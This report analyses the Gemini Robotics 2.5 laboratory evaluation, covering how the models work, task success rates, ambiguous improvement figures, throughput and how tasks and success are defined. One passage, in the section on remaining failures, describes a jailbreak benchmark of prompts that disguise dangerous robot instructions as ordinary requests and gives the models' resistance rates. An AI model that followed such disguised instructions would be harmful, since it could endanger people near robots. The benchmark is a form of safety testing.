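# The Gemini Robotics 2.5 laboratory evaluation on more than 200 tasks

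## The model, the robots and the November 2026 announcement

Gemini Robotics 2.5 is an AI model that controls robots. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research laboratory, released it on 10 November 2026. Carolina Parada (2026), the laboratory's head of robotics, introduced it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action (VLA) model. A VLA takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot movements.

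DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory, according to the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). The portal says DeepMind reported success rates 30–100% higher than an earlier model's, depending on the type of task, and execution 20–30% faster. In a separate proof of concept on Mercedes-Benz production lines, a humanoid robot sorted metal brackets with a 96% success rate, as the car-industry news service Gasgoo reported in *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026).

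A trial is one attempt by a robot at one task from one starting arrangement. The success rate is the share of trials that meet the task's stated end condition, and the baseline is the earlier model that DeepMind compared with the new one. The tasks were physical jobs for arms and hands, such as serving food with tongs, tying a bow on a gift box and pipetting liquid.

### From camera image to movement

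Most robots at work today repeat a fixed routine. An engineer sets a series of positions, and the arm moves through them in order. This works as long as every part is where the engineer assumed it would be. A VLA replaces the routine with a neural network that repeatedly recomputes the movement while the robot is working.

In simplified form, each cycle starts with cameras photographing the scene. Software passes the images to the network along with the instruction, such as "put the mug on the table", and usually the current angles of the robot's joints. The network converts the images and words into lists of numbers and processes them together, which links the word "mug" to the part of the image that shows the mug. It then outputs another list of numbers giving the positions that the joints should reach over the next moment, often as a short sequence. Motor controllers in the robot move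 the joints to those positions, then the cameras take new images and the cycle repeats.

The network learns this ability from examples. In a typical demonstration, a person steers the robot through a task by remote control while a computer records the images and the matching joint movements. Training adjusts the network until its output for a recorded image is close to what the person did at that point. DeepMind starts with Gemini, Google's general model for text and images, which already links words to what things look like, and trains it further on robot data.

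Because the cycle repeats, the robot can recover from small upsets. If the mug slips, the next image shows its new position and the robot adjusts its next movement. Errors can also build up, because each cycle starts from wherever the previous one left the arm and the object. A slightly crooked grasp in the first second can lead to a dropped mug in the tenth. Two trials that look identical at the start can therefore end differently, so a single successful video is weak evidence of how often a robot succeeds.

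DeepMind has added steps at both ends of this basic cycle. In *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, Parada (2025) described a step before the movement, in which the VLA generates reasoning in ordinary language, which AI companies call "thinking". When instructed to sort laundry by colour, the VLA first writes the rule that white clothes go in the white bin and everything else goes in the black one. It then writes the next step, putting a red sweater in the black bin, and the motion, such as moving the sweater closer so that it is easier to pick up. Parada argues that this helps the robot with tasks of several steps and lets people read the reasons for its actions. The second benefit is less certain, since a readable explanation need not match the computation that produced the movement.

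The other addition, a steering mechanism, came with version 2.5. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 reports in *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) that the mechanism adjusts the robot's movements during a task to avoid physical hazards, including people. This kind of steering corrects a model's output after training.

### The planner that does not move the robot

Each cycle of a VLA covers only a moment, but a task such as clearing a table takes minutes. DeepMind therefore uses a second model, the embodied reasoning model (ER), to plan the task, track progress and instruct the VLA. ER is a vision-language model that takes in images and text and outputs text or calls to other software. It never moves the robot's joints directly.

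Google's example, in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, is a request to sort objects into the correct compost, recycling and rubbish bins. The correct bins depend on where the robot is, so the ER model first looks up the local recycling rules online, then matches them to the objects in the camera images and lists the steps. It sends the VLA one plain-language instruction, perhaps to put the can in the blue bin. The VLA runs its cycle of images and movements for that step alone. The ER model checks from the images whether the step has worked, and either sends the next instruction or has the VLA try again.

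If the planner marks a step as finished too early, the robot moves on with the can still in its hand. The July 2026 version was tested on a related skill, finding the moment in a video when a key event happens. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports 91.3% accuracy on these tests, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. The model can also detect that a person has come too close and trigger a safe stop.

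A robot that fails a long job may have had a bad plan or a clumsy grasp, and the success rate does not separate the two. In DeepMind's factory trial, the ER model tracked the workflow while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands, so the 96% result belongs to both models, as 凤凰网 reports.

### A humanoid with fingers and two arms with grippers

Roboticists use the word embodiment for a particular robot body, with its arms, hands or grippers, and sensors. The release names two.

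Apollo 2 is a humanoid robot from the American company Apptronik. DeepMind's models control its body, including a five-fingered hand called the SharpaWave, which has 22 degrees of freedom, or independent ways of moving, such as bending a single finger joint. The Next Web's article *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* describes a demonstration in which Apollo 2 responded to a single spoken request to put a watering can in a green bin low on a set of shelves. The robot fetched the can from a table, carried it across and bent to set it in the bin. The demonstration used the July model. DeepMind's earlier models had moved only the humanoid's upper body, for work at a table.

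The Franka Duo is a simpler robot, with two arms that each end in a parallel gripper. The gripper's two fingers can only slide together and apart. Each arm has seven joints, so a complete command takes eight numbers per arm, including one for the gripper opening, or sixteen for the robot. On Apollo, the two SharpaWave hands alone take 44 numbers, not counting the joints in the arms.

The count is only part of why a hand is harder to control. A gripper can hold an object still by squeezing it hard enough from two opposite sides. A hand may touch the same object with five fingertips and the palm, and the forces from those contacts have to balance even as they shift with the fingers' movement. A little too much pressure from the thumb turns the object. Camera images don't show force, and the fingers tend to cover the points of contact.

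Training data for robot hands also costs more to collect than data for grippers, and it contains more mistakes. A person demonstrating a task with a gripper can open and close it with a trigger. To demonstrate with a robot hand, the operator needs a glove or camera system that tracks every finger, plus a way to translate human finger movements to a hand with different proportions.

In return, a hand can do things that a gripper does awkwardly or not at all, such as turning an object within its grasp or holding tools made for people. To turn an object, a gripper often has to put it down and pick it up again. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, gave knot-tying and sealing a ziplock bag as examples for the SharpaWave hand, and tight packing as one for the Franka grippers. Success rates for packing with grippers and for tying knots with fingers measure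 quite different abilities, even though one model produced both.

### Four releases in twenty months

In March 2025, Google launched the first Gemini Robotics models, a VLA model and an ER model. Google's *Gemini 2.5 for robotics and embodied intelligence* lists the robot companies Agile Robots, Agility Robotics, Boston Dynamics and Enchanted Tools among the early testers.

Gemini Robotics 1.5 followed on 25 September 2025, adding the reasoning step before movement and the ability to transfer skills between types of robot. DeepMind's researchers found that tasks they had shown only to ALOHA 2, a two-armed research robot, also worked on the Apollo humanoid and a two-armed Franka, and the other way round. This transfer is a large part of the case for a general model, which would have little advantage over conventional programming if each new robot needed its own full set of demonstrations.

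Gemini Robotics 2 (30 July 2026) added control of the whole humanoid body and of the 22-degree-of-freedom hand. Its ER model could manage sequences that lasted several minutes and involved hundreds of decisions, and could coordinate more than one robot. A third model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, is a smaller VLA that runs on the robot without an internet connection. Parada reported that it adapts to a new two-armed robot within hours, typically from fewer than 200 examples. Training a general model further for a particular job or robot is called post-training.

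Gemini Robotics 2.5 came less than fifteen weeks after that. *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* (Dotson, 2026) treats the July version as the baseline for the new figures, while Gasgoo refers more loosely to "previous models". If Dotson is right, the reported gains were made between July and November. The release also included ASIMOV-Jailbreak, an open set of test prompts that disguise dangerous instructions to robots as ordinary requests.

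Across these versions, DeepMind has restricted access to the VLA, the model that moves the robot, more than access to the planner. It opened the planner to developers through Google AI Studio, a public website for trying out Google's models, releasing ER 1.5 in September 2025 and ER 2 in July 2026. The VLAs went to selected partners. Version 2.5 is also open only to Google's robotics partners, and 凤凰网 notes that DeepMind has not said whether or when the public will get it. Others who want to test the models can join a waiting list on the product page, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5*. A university laboratory can therefore check claims about the planner independently, but it needs DeepMind's permission to check claims about the VLA.

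### Gemini 4 Argon in the training

Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, may partly explain the speed of this last step. It is a large general-purpose model that Google began to release in late September 2026. It can control robots, although it was not designed to. DeepMind used it while developing Gemini Robotics 2.5 to make practice material and find out why robots failed.

Practice material is scarce because real demonstrations take a robot, an operator and a lot of time. Simulation takes fewer resources, but somebody has to build the scene, with objects of the right shape and weight and hinges that turn the right way. According to 智东西, Argon uses images of a real scene to build a digital twin, a simulated copy realistic enough to practise in, and then generates thousands of varied practice runs. DeepMind combines these with real demonstrations so that robots adapt faster to new scenes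 and objects. Real demonstrations are still needed because simulated physics is only approximate, especially for cloth and other things that bend.

A month before the release, Kanishka Rao of DeepMind's robotics team had published a more concrete example in *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026). Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, was fitted with an arm on its back and had to throw drink cans into a bin that opens with a foot pedal. Argon first built a working model of the bin in MuJoCo, a widely used physics simulator, and practised balancing the robot on three legs while pressing the pedal with the fourth. It then directed the real robot to step on the pedal and drop the cans in. Rao also reported a score of 87% on ERQA, a benchmark of questions about physical and spatial problems. This score makes it more plausible that Argon can interpret a scene correctly, though answering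 questions about a scene is easier than reproducing its physics.

Argon's second job is to infer from video why a robot failed at a task. The proposed fix is then tested in simulation and on real robots. Engineers would otherwise have to watch the recordings themselves, which is slow with hundreds of tasks and many attempts at each. Neither Gasgoo nor 智东西 quantifies how much Argon contributed to the improvement in version 2.5.

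This way of working also affects what a success rate means. If a team finds the cause of a failure on one task, trains the robot on a thousand simulated versions of the same scene and then tests it on that task again, the new score is a fair measure of how well the robot does the task after targeted practice. It is much weaker evidence of how well the robot would do a task it has not practised.

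## The reported success rates and speeds

DeepMind's range of 30–100% summarises more than 200 tasks. DeepMind's charts also show individual tasks, and 智东西 gives the old and new success rates for seven of them. The table adds the gain in percentage points, the relative improvement (that gain divided by the old rate) and, in the last column, the percentage by which the failure rate fell. For example, a rise from 40% to 60% is a gain of 20 points and a relative improvement of 50%.

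| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 | Gain in points | Relative improvement | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% | 93 | no value | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging mug and putting it on a table | 29% | 75% | 46 | 159% | 65% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% | 52 | no value | 52% |
| Serving pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% | 95 | 1,900% | 100% |
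| Untying a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% | 70 | no value | 70% |
| Hanging up a cardigan | 0% | 62% | 62 | no value | 62% |
| Folding trousers | 0% | 40% | 40 | no value | 40% |

The earlier model scored 0% on five of the seven tasks, so relative improvement can't be calculated for them. On those five, the new model did things that the earlier one never managed in the trials. Only on the mug and pastry tasks did the earlier model sometimes succeed and the new one succeed more often.

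A robot that comes close to finishing a task can also score 0%, because a success rate counts only completed attempts. For example, if the earlier model lowered the toolbox lid every time but left it slightly open, it would score 0%, and one small correction at the end of the movement could raise the score to 93%.

For the September 2025 model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* reports progress scores, which are more lenient than success rates because they give partial credit for the steps a robot completes. The model scored 0.83 out of 1 in conditions like those in its training, 0.70 on new tasks and 0.54 on tests that required new movements. A robot could score 0.70 by finishing seven tasks in ten, or by getting 70% of the way through every task and finishing none. The 2025 scores are therefore not directly comparable with the 2026 success rates.

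The new model's success rates vary widely. It does best with the tongs and the toolbox lid, and worst with trousers, loose rubbish and the cardigan. It folds the trousers in only 40% of trials. Seven tasks are too few to establish a pattern, but this one would not surprise a roboticist. Trousers are harder to handle than a hinged lid because they can lie in countless shapes and change shape at every touch, while the lid can move in only one way.

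The table gives success rates for seven tasks, but not for some that DeepMind uses to illustrate the model, such as pipetting liquid and tying a bow on a gift box. It includes untying a bow, which is usually easier than tying one because pulling one loose end may be enough. Tying a bow requires forming two loops and holding them in place.

The reported results also omit tying a rubbish bag and sealing a Ziplock bag, two tasks at which the July model had relatively low success rates, according to The Star's *Google unveils Gemini AI for robots struggling with dexterity* (2026). New figures for those tasks would have shown directly whether DeepMind had fixed problems it already knew about.

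The average success rate over the seven tasks rises from about 5% to about 70%. This average is a poor guide to the other tasks, because the seven make up less than 4% of the total and DeepMind, which was announcing a product, chose which results to chart and had good reason to pick the largest gains.

### Which model is the baseline

Neither Chinese outlet names the earlier model used as the baseline for the robot tasks. Dotson takes it to be Gemini Robotics 2, the July model. This is very probably right, because 凤凰网 describes the July planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, as the previous generation's baseline in a safety test from the same release.

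The version number alone does not identify the baseline, because the July release also included the smaller On-Device model. That model would have been easier to outperform, although no report suggests that DeepMind chose it. The fairness of the comparison also depends on whether the baseline had trained on the test tasks.

The zeros in the table are not typical of the July model. The Star reports that it unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time in Google's tests. That takes fairly good control of the fingers or grippers, so the 0% on a toolbox lid looks more like a gap in what the model had learned than a general lack of dexterity.

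### Three readings of the 30–100% range

Press reports give three versions of DeepMind's main claim. 智东西 reports a relative improvement of 30–100% across different types of task. 凤凰网, which paraphrases DeepMind's blog post, also reports an increase of 30–100%, depending on the type of task, but does not say whether it is relative or in percentage points. Dotson reports that the new model achieves "a 30% to 100% success rate depending on the task"; these figures are the success rates themselves and do not show how much the rates rose.

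The implied success rate depends heavily on which reading is used. If the earlier model succeeded 40% of the time on a type of task, a relative improvement of 30% would bring the rate to 52%, and one of 100% would bring it to 80%. A gain of 30 percentage points would bring it to 70%, and a gain of 100 points would be impossible. On Dotson's reading, the new rate could be anything from 30% upwards, which includes rates below the earlier 40%.

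If the range is a relative improvement, it cannot describe single tasks, because the 159% for the mug is outside it, as is the twentyfold rise for serving pastries, from 5% to 100%. It would have to describe averages over types of task, which is how 智东西 and 凤凰网 present it. DeepMind has reported results by category before, in the progress scores for version 1.5.

Relative improvement also can't be calculated for a task that started at 0%. To produce such an average, DeepMind would have had to either leave out those tasks or average the success rates within each type first and then compare the old average with the new one.

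An invented example shows how this could produce the published range. Suppose a type has 40 tasks, including the pastries, the bow, the cardigan and the trousers. On the other 36, the earlier model averages 45% and the new one 51%. With large gains on those four, the average over all 40 rises from about 41% to about 53%, a relative improvement of 30%, which is the bottom of DeepMind's range. To reach the top, the average on the other 36 tasks would have to rise from 45% to about 83%.

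Percentage points seem to fit the table better, since all seven gains lie between 40 and 95 points, well within the range. But it is hard to believe that a whole type of task could gain 100 points, because the earlier model would have to fail every trial of every task in it and the new model would have to succeed in every one. That can happen with a single task.

The lower end of the range is also hard to explain if the range covers every task. A minimum gain of 30 points would mean that the earlier model had not exceeded 70% on any of more than 200 tasks. But the July model unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time, so the largest possible gain on that task was 8 points. For the range to hold, DeepMind would have had to leave that task out of the evaluation.

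Dotson's reading also fits the table, where the new rates run from 40% to 100%. The upper end matches because the pastry task reached 100%. But both Chinese outlets describe an increase, and a company that had measured an increase would be unlikely to advertise the success rates alone when the lowest was 30%.

The range most likely refers to relative improvements in the average for each task type. Of the three possible meanings, only this one allows a 100% increase for a whole type without requiring perfect results. The evidence for it is still thin, since the word "relative" comes from one outlet and may be that reporter's interpretation. The old and new averages for a single task type would settle the question.

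If the relative reading is correct, a type whose average doubled must have started at 50% or lower, because no success rate can exceed 100%. A type that improved by 30% must have started at 77% or lower. The range sets no lower limit on the starting rate, since a rise from 2% to 4% would also count as a 100% improvement.

### The starting level and the remaining failures

A relative improvement is hard to judge without the starting level. A rise in success rate from 5% to 10% is a 100% improvement, and so is a rise from 40% to 80%. After the first, the robot still fails nine times out of ten, and in practice somebody else has to do the job. After the second, it fails in 20 of 100 trials instead of 60, and it may be useful wherever a person can step in when it fails.

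The effect of a 30% improvement, the lower end of DeepMind's range, also depends on the starting success rate. A robot that starts at 50% rises to 65%, which reduces its failures from 50 to 35 per 100 trials, a 30% drop. A robot that starts at 75% rises to 97.5%, which reduces its failures from 25 to 2.5 per 100 trials, a 90% drop.

For anyone running a robot, the failure rate is often more useful than the success rate, because each failure may mean a dropped object, a delay or a call for help. Failures also add up over a long job. If the robot completes each step of a five-step job 93% of the time, as it did with the toolbox lid, it completes the whole job only about 70% of the time, assuming that the steps fail independently and that one failed step spoils the job. Even the 96% success rate from the factory trial means one failure in every 25 attempts.

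According to 智东西, the release's new steering mechanism raised the rate at which robots completed tasks safely by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. The outlet attributes these gains to the mechanism itself, so DeepMind probably compared the model with and without steering rather than against the July model.

The report does not give the rates of safe task completion with and without steering. If robots near obstacles completed 60% of their tasks safely without steering, a relative gain of 33% would raise that to 80%, and a gain of 33 percentage points would raise it to 93%. The remaining failures could be serious or harmless, because a robot fails to complete a task safely if it finishes but brushes against a person, or if it stops well away from the person and never finishes.

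One comparison in the release includes both scores and both models' names. On ASIMOV-Jailbreak, the set of several hundred prompts that disguise dangerous instructions, Gemini Robotics ER 2 resisted 82% of the attacks and Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5%. This is a relative improvement of 21%, below the range for the robot tasks, but the share of successful attacks fell much more sharply, from 18% to 0.5%.

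凤凰网 points out that the 99.5% score belongs to Argon, not Gemini Robotics 2.5. Argon's score is weak evidence about the VLA it helped develop. Refusing a disguised instruction is also a different skill from moving an arm safely after accepting an instruction.

### What "20–30% faster" could mean

The speed claim is similarly ambiguous, though less so. "25% faster" can mean that the robot works at 1.25 times the old rate, so a task that used to take 60 seconds takes 48. It can also mean that the robot takes 25% less time, so the same task takes 45 seconds. The table shows both calculations.

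| Reported gain | New time if the rate of work rose | New time if the duration fell |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 seconds | 48 seconds |
| 25% | 48 seconds | 45 seconds |
| 30% | 46 seconds | 42 seconds |

Both 智东西 and 凤凰网 describe an increase in speed, which favours the first meaning. The two meanings differ by at most about four seconds per minute, so the choice between them matters little.

The speed figure depends much more on which trials DeepMind timed. If it timed only successful ones, the comparison would exclude the five tasks with a baseline of 0%, because the earlier model had no successful trials to time. The pastry task would contribute very few times, since the earlier model succeeded in only one trial in 20. The speed figure would then come mostly from tasks that the earlier model could already do, not from those with the largest gains in success.

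Timing only the successes can also make the new model look slower than it is. For example, the earlier model moved the mug to the table in 29% of trials, probably the easier ones, with the handle facing the robot and nothing in the way. The new model succeeded in 75% of trials, including some where the mug hung awkwardly and took longer to free, so its average includes slower successes that the earlier model's does not. A fairer comparison would use only the starting arrangements in which both models succeeded.

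If DeepMind timed the failures as well, the average time per trial could fall without the robot moving any faster. For example, if each success takes 60 seconds and each failed trial runs until a 120-second limit, a model that succeeds 40% of the time averages 96 seconds per trial, while one that succeeds 75% of the time averages 75 seconds. That is 22% less time, or a 28% speed-up, and both figures are within DeepMind's range.

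The effect reverses when failures end early. If a successful trial takes 60 seconds and a failed one stops after 20 because the robot has dropped the object, the average time per trial goes up from 36 seconds to 50 as the success rate rises from 40% to 75%, so the better robot looks slower. A time per trial is hard to interpret unless the tester explains when a trial ends.

A real gain in speed could come from faster arms, fewer attempts to grasp each object, or a neural network that takes less time to compute each movement. None of the press accounts separates these causes. The difference would matter to a factory because faster arms would increase the force of a collision, whereas fewer grasp attempts wouldn't.

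The starting level also matters for speed. In July, Parada acknowledged that DeepMind's robots still had progress to make in movement speed, and a slow robot may still be slow after a 20–30% improvement. For example, if a task took the robot 60 seconds before the improvement and takes a person 15, the new model would still take about three times as long as the person. The reports give only percentages, so readers can't compare the robot's times with a person's.

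### Successes per hour

Throughput, the number of successful completions per hour, combines success rate and speed. A robot that takes 60 seconds per attempt makes 60 attempts an hour, and at a success rate of 40% it completes 24 of them. If the time falls to 48 seconds and the success rate rises to 60%, it makes 75 attempts and completes 45. Throughput nearly doubles, to 1.875 times its original level, because the success rate is 1.5 times as high and the robot makes 1.25 times as many attempts.

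DeepMind's two ranges allow a rough estimate of the new model's throughput. If the 30–100% is a relative improvement in success rate, the 20–30% is a faster rate of work, and both apply to the same tasks, throughput would be between 1.56 and 2.6 times as high as before. The third assumption is the weakest, because the types of task that gained most in success rate may not be the ones that gained most in speed.

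This simple calculation treats a failure as a lost attempt and nothing more. In practice somebody may have to pick up the object, free the gripper or put the scene back in order. If *p* is the success rate, *t* the time per attempt in seconds and *c* the extra time that each failure costs, then

successes per hour = 3,600 × *p* ÷ (*t* + (1 − *p*) × *c*)

If each failure wastes two minutes, the first robot in the example completes about 11 tasks an hour instead of 24, and the second completes 22.5 instead of 45. The second robot goes from slightly less than twice as productive as the first to slightly more than twice. The more time a failure wastes, the more the success rate matters compared with speed, so a fast robot that often jams can be less useful than a slow one that rarely does.

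The robotics company Physical Intelligence reported throughput for its π*0.6 model in November 2025. This measure removes much of the ambiguity about timing if the clock keeps running through failures and the cleanup after them. Testers then cannot improve the result by leaving out failed trials, and a robot that rushes and drops things gains nothing from its speed. DeepMind's separate ranges for success and speed cannot replace throughput without success rates and times for the same tasks.

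### What DeepMind has disclosed

DeepMind's own public account of the evaluation is Parada's announcement of 10 November. 智东西 and 凤凰网 give secondhand reports of it, and the next table lists what those reports contain on each point a reader would need to judge the results. A point missing from both reports may still appear in the announcement.

| Point | What the two reports contain |
|---|---|
| Number of tasks | More than 200 |
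| Success rates for single tasks | Old and new rates for seven tasks |
| Overall gain in success | 30–100%, depending on the type of task |
| Types of task and their averages | Some examples of types, but no complete list and no averages |
| Overall gain in speed | 20–30%, with no times in seconds |
| Earlier model | An unnamed baseline |
| Robots | Apollo 2 and the Franka Duo as supported robots, with no list of which one did which task |
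| Definition of success for each task | None |
| Number of trials and confidence intervals | None |
| Treatment of failed trials in the timing | None |
| Tasks on which the new model did worse | None |

A confidence interval is the range of true success rates compatible with the trials, at a stated level of confidence. Without one, or at least the number of trials, a reader cannot tell how much of a difference might be due to luck. The gains in the table of seven tasks are so large that luck is unlikely to explain most of them. Luck is a more plausible explanation for gains on tasks outside the charts, which may be much smaller.

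The missing information about robots also affects the comparison between the two models. If the earlier model closed the toolbox with a five-fingered hand and the new one used a gripper, part of the gain would come from the hardware. Nothing in the reports suggests that DeepMind changed robots, but the published rates alone do not rule it out.

The last row of the table matters because an average can rise while performance on some tasks falls. Training a model on new skills can damage old ones, which machine-learning researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A 30% gain for a whole type of task could include several tasks on which the July model was better. A company already using the July model for one of those tasks would want to know that before switching.

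DeepMind could easily fill most of the same gaps where they appear in the announcement. It must already have an old and a new success rate for each task to calculate averages over its task types. Publishing those pairs, with the number of trials for each, would show any tasks on which the success rate fell and let outsiders calculate the gain in relative terms or in percentage points.

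## Choosing the tasks and defining success

A success rate depends on the task as much as on the robot. "Fold the trousers" can mean folding a pair that already lies flat, or pulling a crumpled pair out of a basket and folding it into a neat rectangle. A model might succeed at the easy version in nine of ten trials but fail every trial of the hard one. So before the first trial, testers have to decide which tasks to test and what counts as finished.

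In two technical reports, Google DeepMind explained how it chose tasks and defined success for earlier models. *Gemini Robotics* (2025), published in March, covers the first models. The second report, published in October, covers version 1.5 and includes many of the instructions and scoring rules in full.

### From a skill to a test

Choosing the tasks starts with a list of skills. For version 2.5, 智东西 lists tool use, soft materials that change shape, careful handling of fragile objects, multi-step jobs, and contact-heavy work, in which the robot has to keep pushing or sliding one thing against another. These skills fail in different ways. If a pair of tongs turns slightly in the hand, the tips move much further than the fingers. Too much force breaks a fragile object, and too little drops it. In contact-heavy work, a part that is a millimetre out of line can jam. A test set made up mostly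 of picking things up and putting them down would miss nearly all of these failures.

Testers then choose tasks for each skill. They can't draw them at random, because nobody has a list of all the jobs that hands do, so the average success rate depends on the mix they choose. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of trials with rigid objects and 40% with cloth. It averages 77.5% on a set of 150 rigid-object tasks and 50 cloth tasks, but 52.5% on a set of 50 rigid-object tasks and 150 cloth tasks. DeepMind reported its gains by type of task, which limits the problem but doesn't remove it, since each type has its own mix of easy and hard tasks.

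A task can show little or no improvement if the old model already completes it nearly every time or if both models fail at it. Developers therefore prefer tasks that the old model does badly and the new one might complete. This is sensible while they are building a model, but in a published comparison it inflates the gain because it leaves out tasks on which the two models are about equal. The usual safeguard is to fix the list of tasks before anyone has seen the new model's results, and neither Chinese outlet reports when DeepMind fixed its list.

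Each task also needs an instruction with one correct outcome. "Put the can away" is too vague. One of DeepMind's 2025 instructions for the Apollo humanoid specified the leftmost green Pringles can on the top shelf of a black rack and required the left hand. With that much detail, a tester can tell whether the robot misunderstood the instruction (it chose the wrong can) or moved clumsily (it dropped the correct one).

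The next step is to choose the objects and their starting positions. In 2025, DeepMind built three scenes for the two-armed Franka robot. The first was a workbench with tools hanging on a vertical panel. The second was a desk with a real computer, where the robot had to plug in and unplug cables. The third used a standard assembly board from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, on which the robot fitted belts and a chain around pulleys and sprockets.

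A task's difficulty can depend more on where the objects start than on which objects they are. A plug lying in the open and pointing at its socket is much easier to insert than one under a coil of cable. 智东西 reports that version 2.5 had a 40% success rate at folding trousers, but doesn't give their starting position. That rate would be impressive if the trousers started in a crumpled heap and mediocre if they started flat.

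### Changing the scene, the wording or the movement

A robot that has practised a task may have learned little more than one sequence of movements in one room. In robotics, generalisation is the ability to cope when something differs from the training.

DeepMind's team first tested its models informally. Meares (2025), in *How we built the new family of Gemini Robotics models*, recounts that before the launch of the first models, Parada gathered her colleagues and they asked a two-armed ALOHA robot to do tasks it had not done before, with objects it had not seen. Improvised tests like these are good for finding surprises, but they don't produce a success rate, and people tend to remember the successes.

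The benchmark in the 2025 reports is more systematic. For most of its tests, Google DeepMind took a task the robot had practised and changed one aspect of it. The October report adds tests on entirely new tasks. The table shows what changed in each category and DeepMind's progress scores, out of 1, for version 1.5.

| Category | What differs from training | Progress score |
|---|---|---|
| Practised tasks | Nothing major | 0.83 |
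| Visual | Background, lighting, textures or extra objects in view | 0.81 |
| Instruction | Rephrasing, typing errors, another language, more or less detail | 0.76 |
| Action | Starting positions or objects that require adapted or new movements | 0.54 |
| Task | A new task in a new environment | 0.70 |

In some of the wording tests, the Franka had to hang up a pair of headphones on the instruction "Hong the eadphones to te wal", take down a roll of tape when told "quitar la cinta", and find a brush from the description "the object used for cleaning". Version 1.5's performance fell only slightly when the wording or appearance changed. It fell far more when the robot had to move differently, as in a test where it had to push a drink all the way across a table after practising only short pushes. A factory using this model would probably have less trouble after repainting its walls than after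 changing the angle at which a part is inserted.

Scores were higher on new tasks than on new movements, even though Google DeepMind calls task generalisation the most comprehensive of the four categories. The new tasks were probably easier for the arms. They included wiping a toaster with a cloth and moving a bottle to a shelf, which involve new words and objects but ordinary movements. The scores are therefore useful for comparing two models within a category, but much less useful for comparing categories.

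The variations count towards the task total. For ALOHA, the October report reuses 20 dexterity tasks and 68 generalisation tests from the March report, and adds five tests of new movements and 12 new tasks. The Franka has 44 tasks, 20 practised and 24 varied, and Apollo has 24. Both robots are also tested on the 12 new tasks. Further tests of multi-step jobs and of skills carried over from one robot to another bring the total to 230.

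The 230 tasks don't amount to 230 skills, since taking down the roll of tape counts once in English and again in Spanish. 智东西 describes the more than 200 tasks for version 2.5 as different tasks, but that could reasonably include two wordings of the same job. If DeepMind counted them that way, the evaluation covers fewer skills than tasks.

The examples suggest that DeepMind did not simply reuse its 2025 task set for version 2.5, although the totals are similar. Most of the 2025 tasks tested generalisation, and DeepMind acknowledged at the time that version 1.5 was no more dexterous than its predecessor. The new examples, which involve tongs, bows and trousers, mainly test dexterity. Some of the old tasks may still be in the new set.

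DeepMind was still varying its tests in this way in July 2026. The model card for that month's On-Device model describes tests of scene, instruction and action, partly in simulation (Google DeepMind, 2026). A model card is a short, standard summary of how a developer built and evaluated a model. In late November, Google DeepMind's *Model cards* listed cards for the On-Device model and the July planner, but none for Gemini Robotics 2.5 or the main July VLA. Neither Chinese outlet reports separate generalisation results for version 2.5, so its gains could come entirely from familiar scenes and wordings.

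### What counts as finished

A good end condition lets two people watch the same recording and reach the same verdict. "No crumbs remain inside the taped square" is easier to agree on than "the table is clean", provided that the cameras show the whole square. Even simple tasks can be hard to see well enough to judge. In DeepMind's example, a robot has to put a pack of biscuits on a shelf next to a blue bowl, and no single camera shows enough to judge the result.

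DeepMind's 2025 end conditions were short, and some were lenient. For full marks at wiping a table, the robot only had to move the cloth back and forth over part of the table. For moving an egg from its box to a tray, it had to use the correct hand, but it lost no marks for breaking the egg (which may have been a toy). These conditions suited tests of whether a robot can follow an instruction with unfamiliar objects, but a cleaning company or a kitchen would need stricter ones.

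The success rate also depends on how many attempts the robot gets. In one 2025 task, the robot had to put a chocolate snack in a plastic container, and it could try to place the snack five times before the scoring rule counted a failure. If each try works 40% of the time, independently of the others, the robot succeeds within five tries 92% of the time. The same skill can therefore be scored as 40% or 92%, so a success rate means little without a limit on attempts or time.

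The results for version 2.5 also depend on what counts as success. Closing a toolbox could mean just shutting the lid or also latching it. Sweeping could mean clearing all the rubbish or nearly all of it, and the 52% for sweeping could be much higher or lower under a different rule. A lenient rule would affect the comparison with the earlier model less than the rates themselves, as long as DeepMind applied the same rule to both models.

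### Success rate or progress score

Suppose that folding trousers takes five steps: picking them up, laying them flat, folding one leg over the other, folding the result in half, and folding it in half again. A robot that always completes the first four steps and always fails the fifth has a success rate of 0%. If each step earns a fifth of the credit, its progress score is 80%. A customer who needs folded trousers would care about the success rate, while the progress score helps an engineer see how much of the task already works.

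The choice of score also changes how large an improvement looks. Suppose that the robot stops at its first failed step and has the same chance *q* of completing each step it reaches. Then

success rate = *q*⁵

progress score = (*q* + *q*² + *q*³ + *q*⁴ + *q*⁵) ÷ 5

If a new model raises *q* from 50% to 83%, the success rate rises from about 3% to 39%, more than twelve times as high, while the progress score rises from 19% to 59%, about three times as high. A model with a true success rate of 3% can easily score 0% in a short series of trials. An improvement of this size in each step would therefore be enough to produce a jump like DeepMind's from 0% to 40% on trousers, even if the earlier model could already do each step half the time.

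In 2025, DeepMind mainly reported progress scores, because they measure multi-step tasks more finely, and put success rates in an appendix. For skills transferred between robots, it reported both in the main text to show that the robots had finished the tasks, not just started them. 智东西's task results for version 2.5 are success rates, which are easier for outsiders to interpret.

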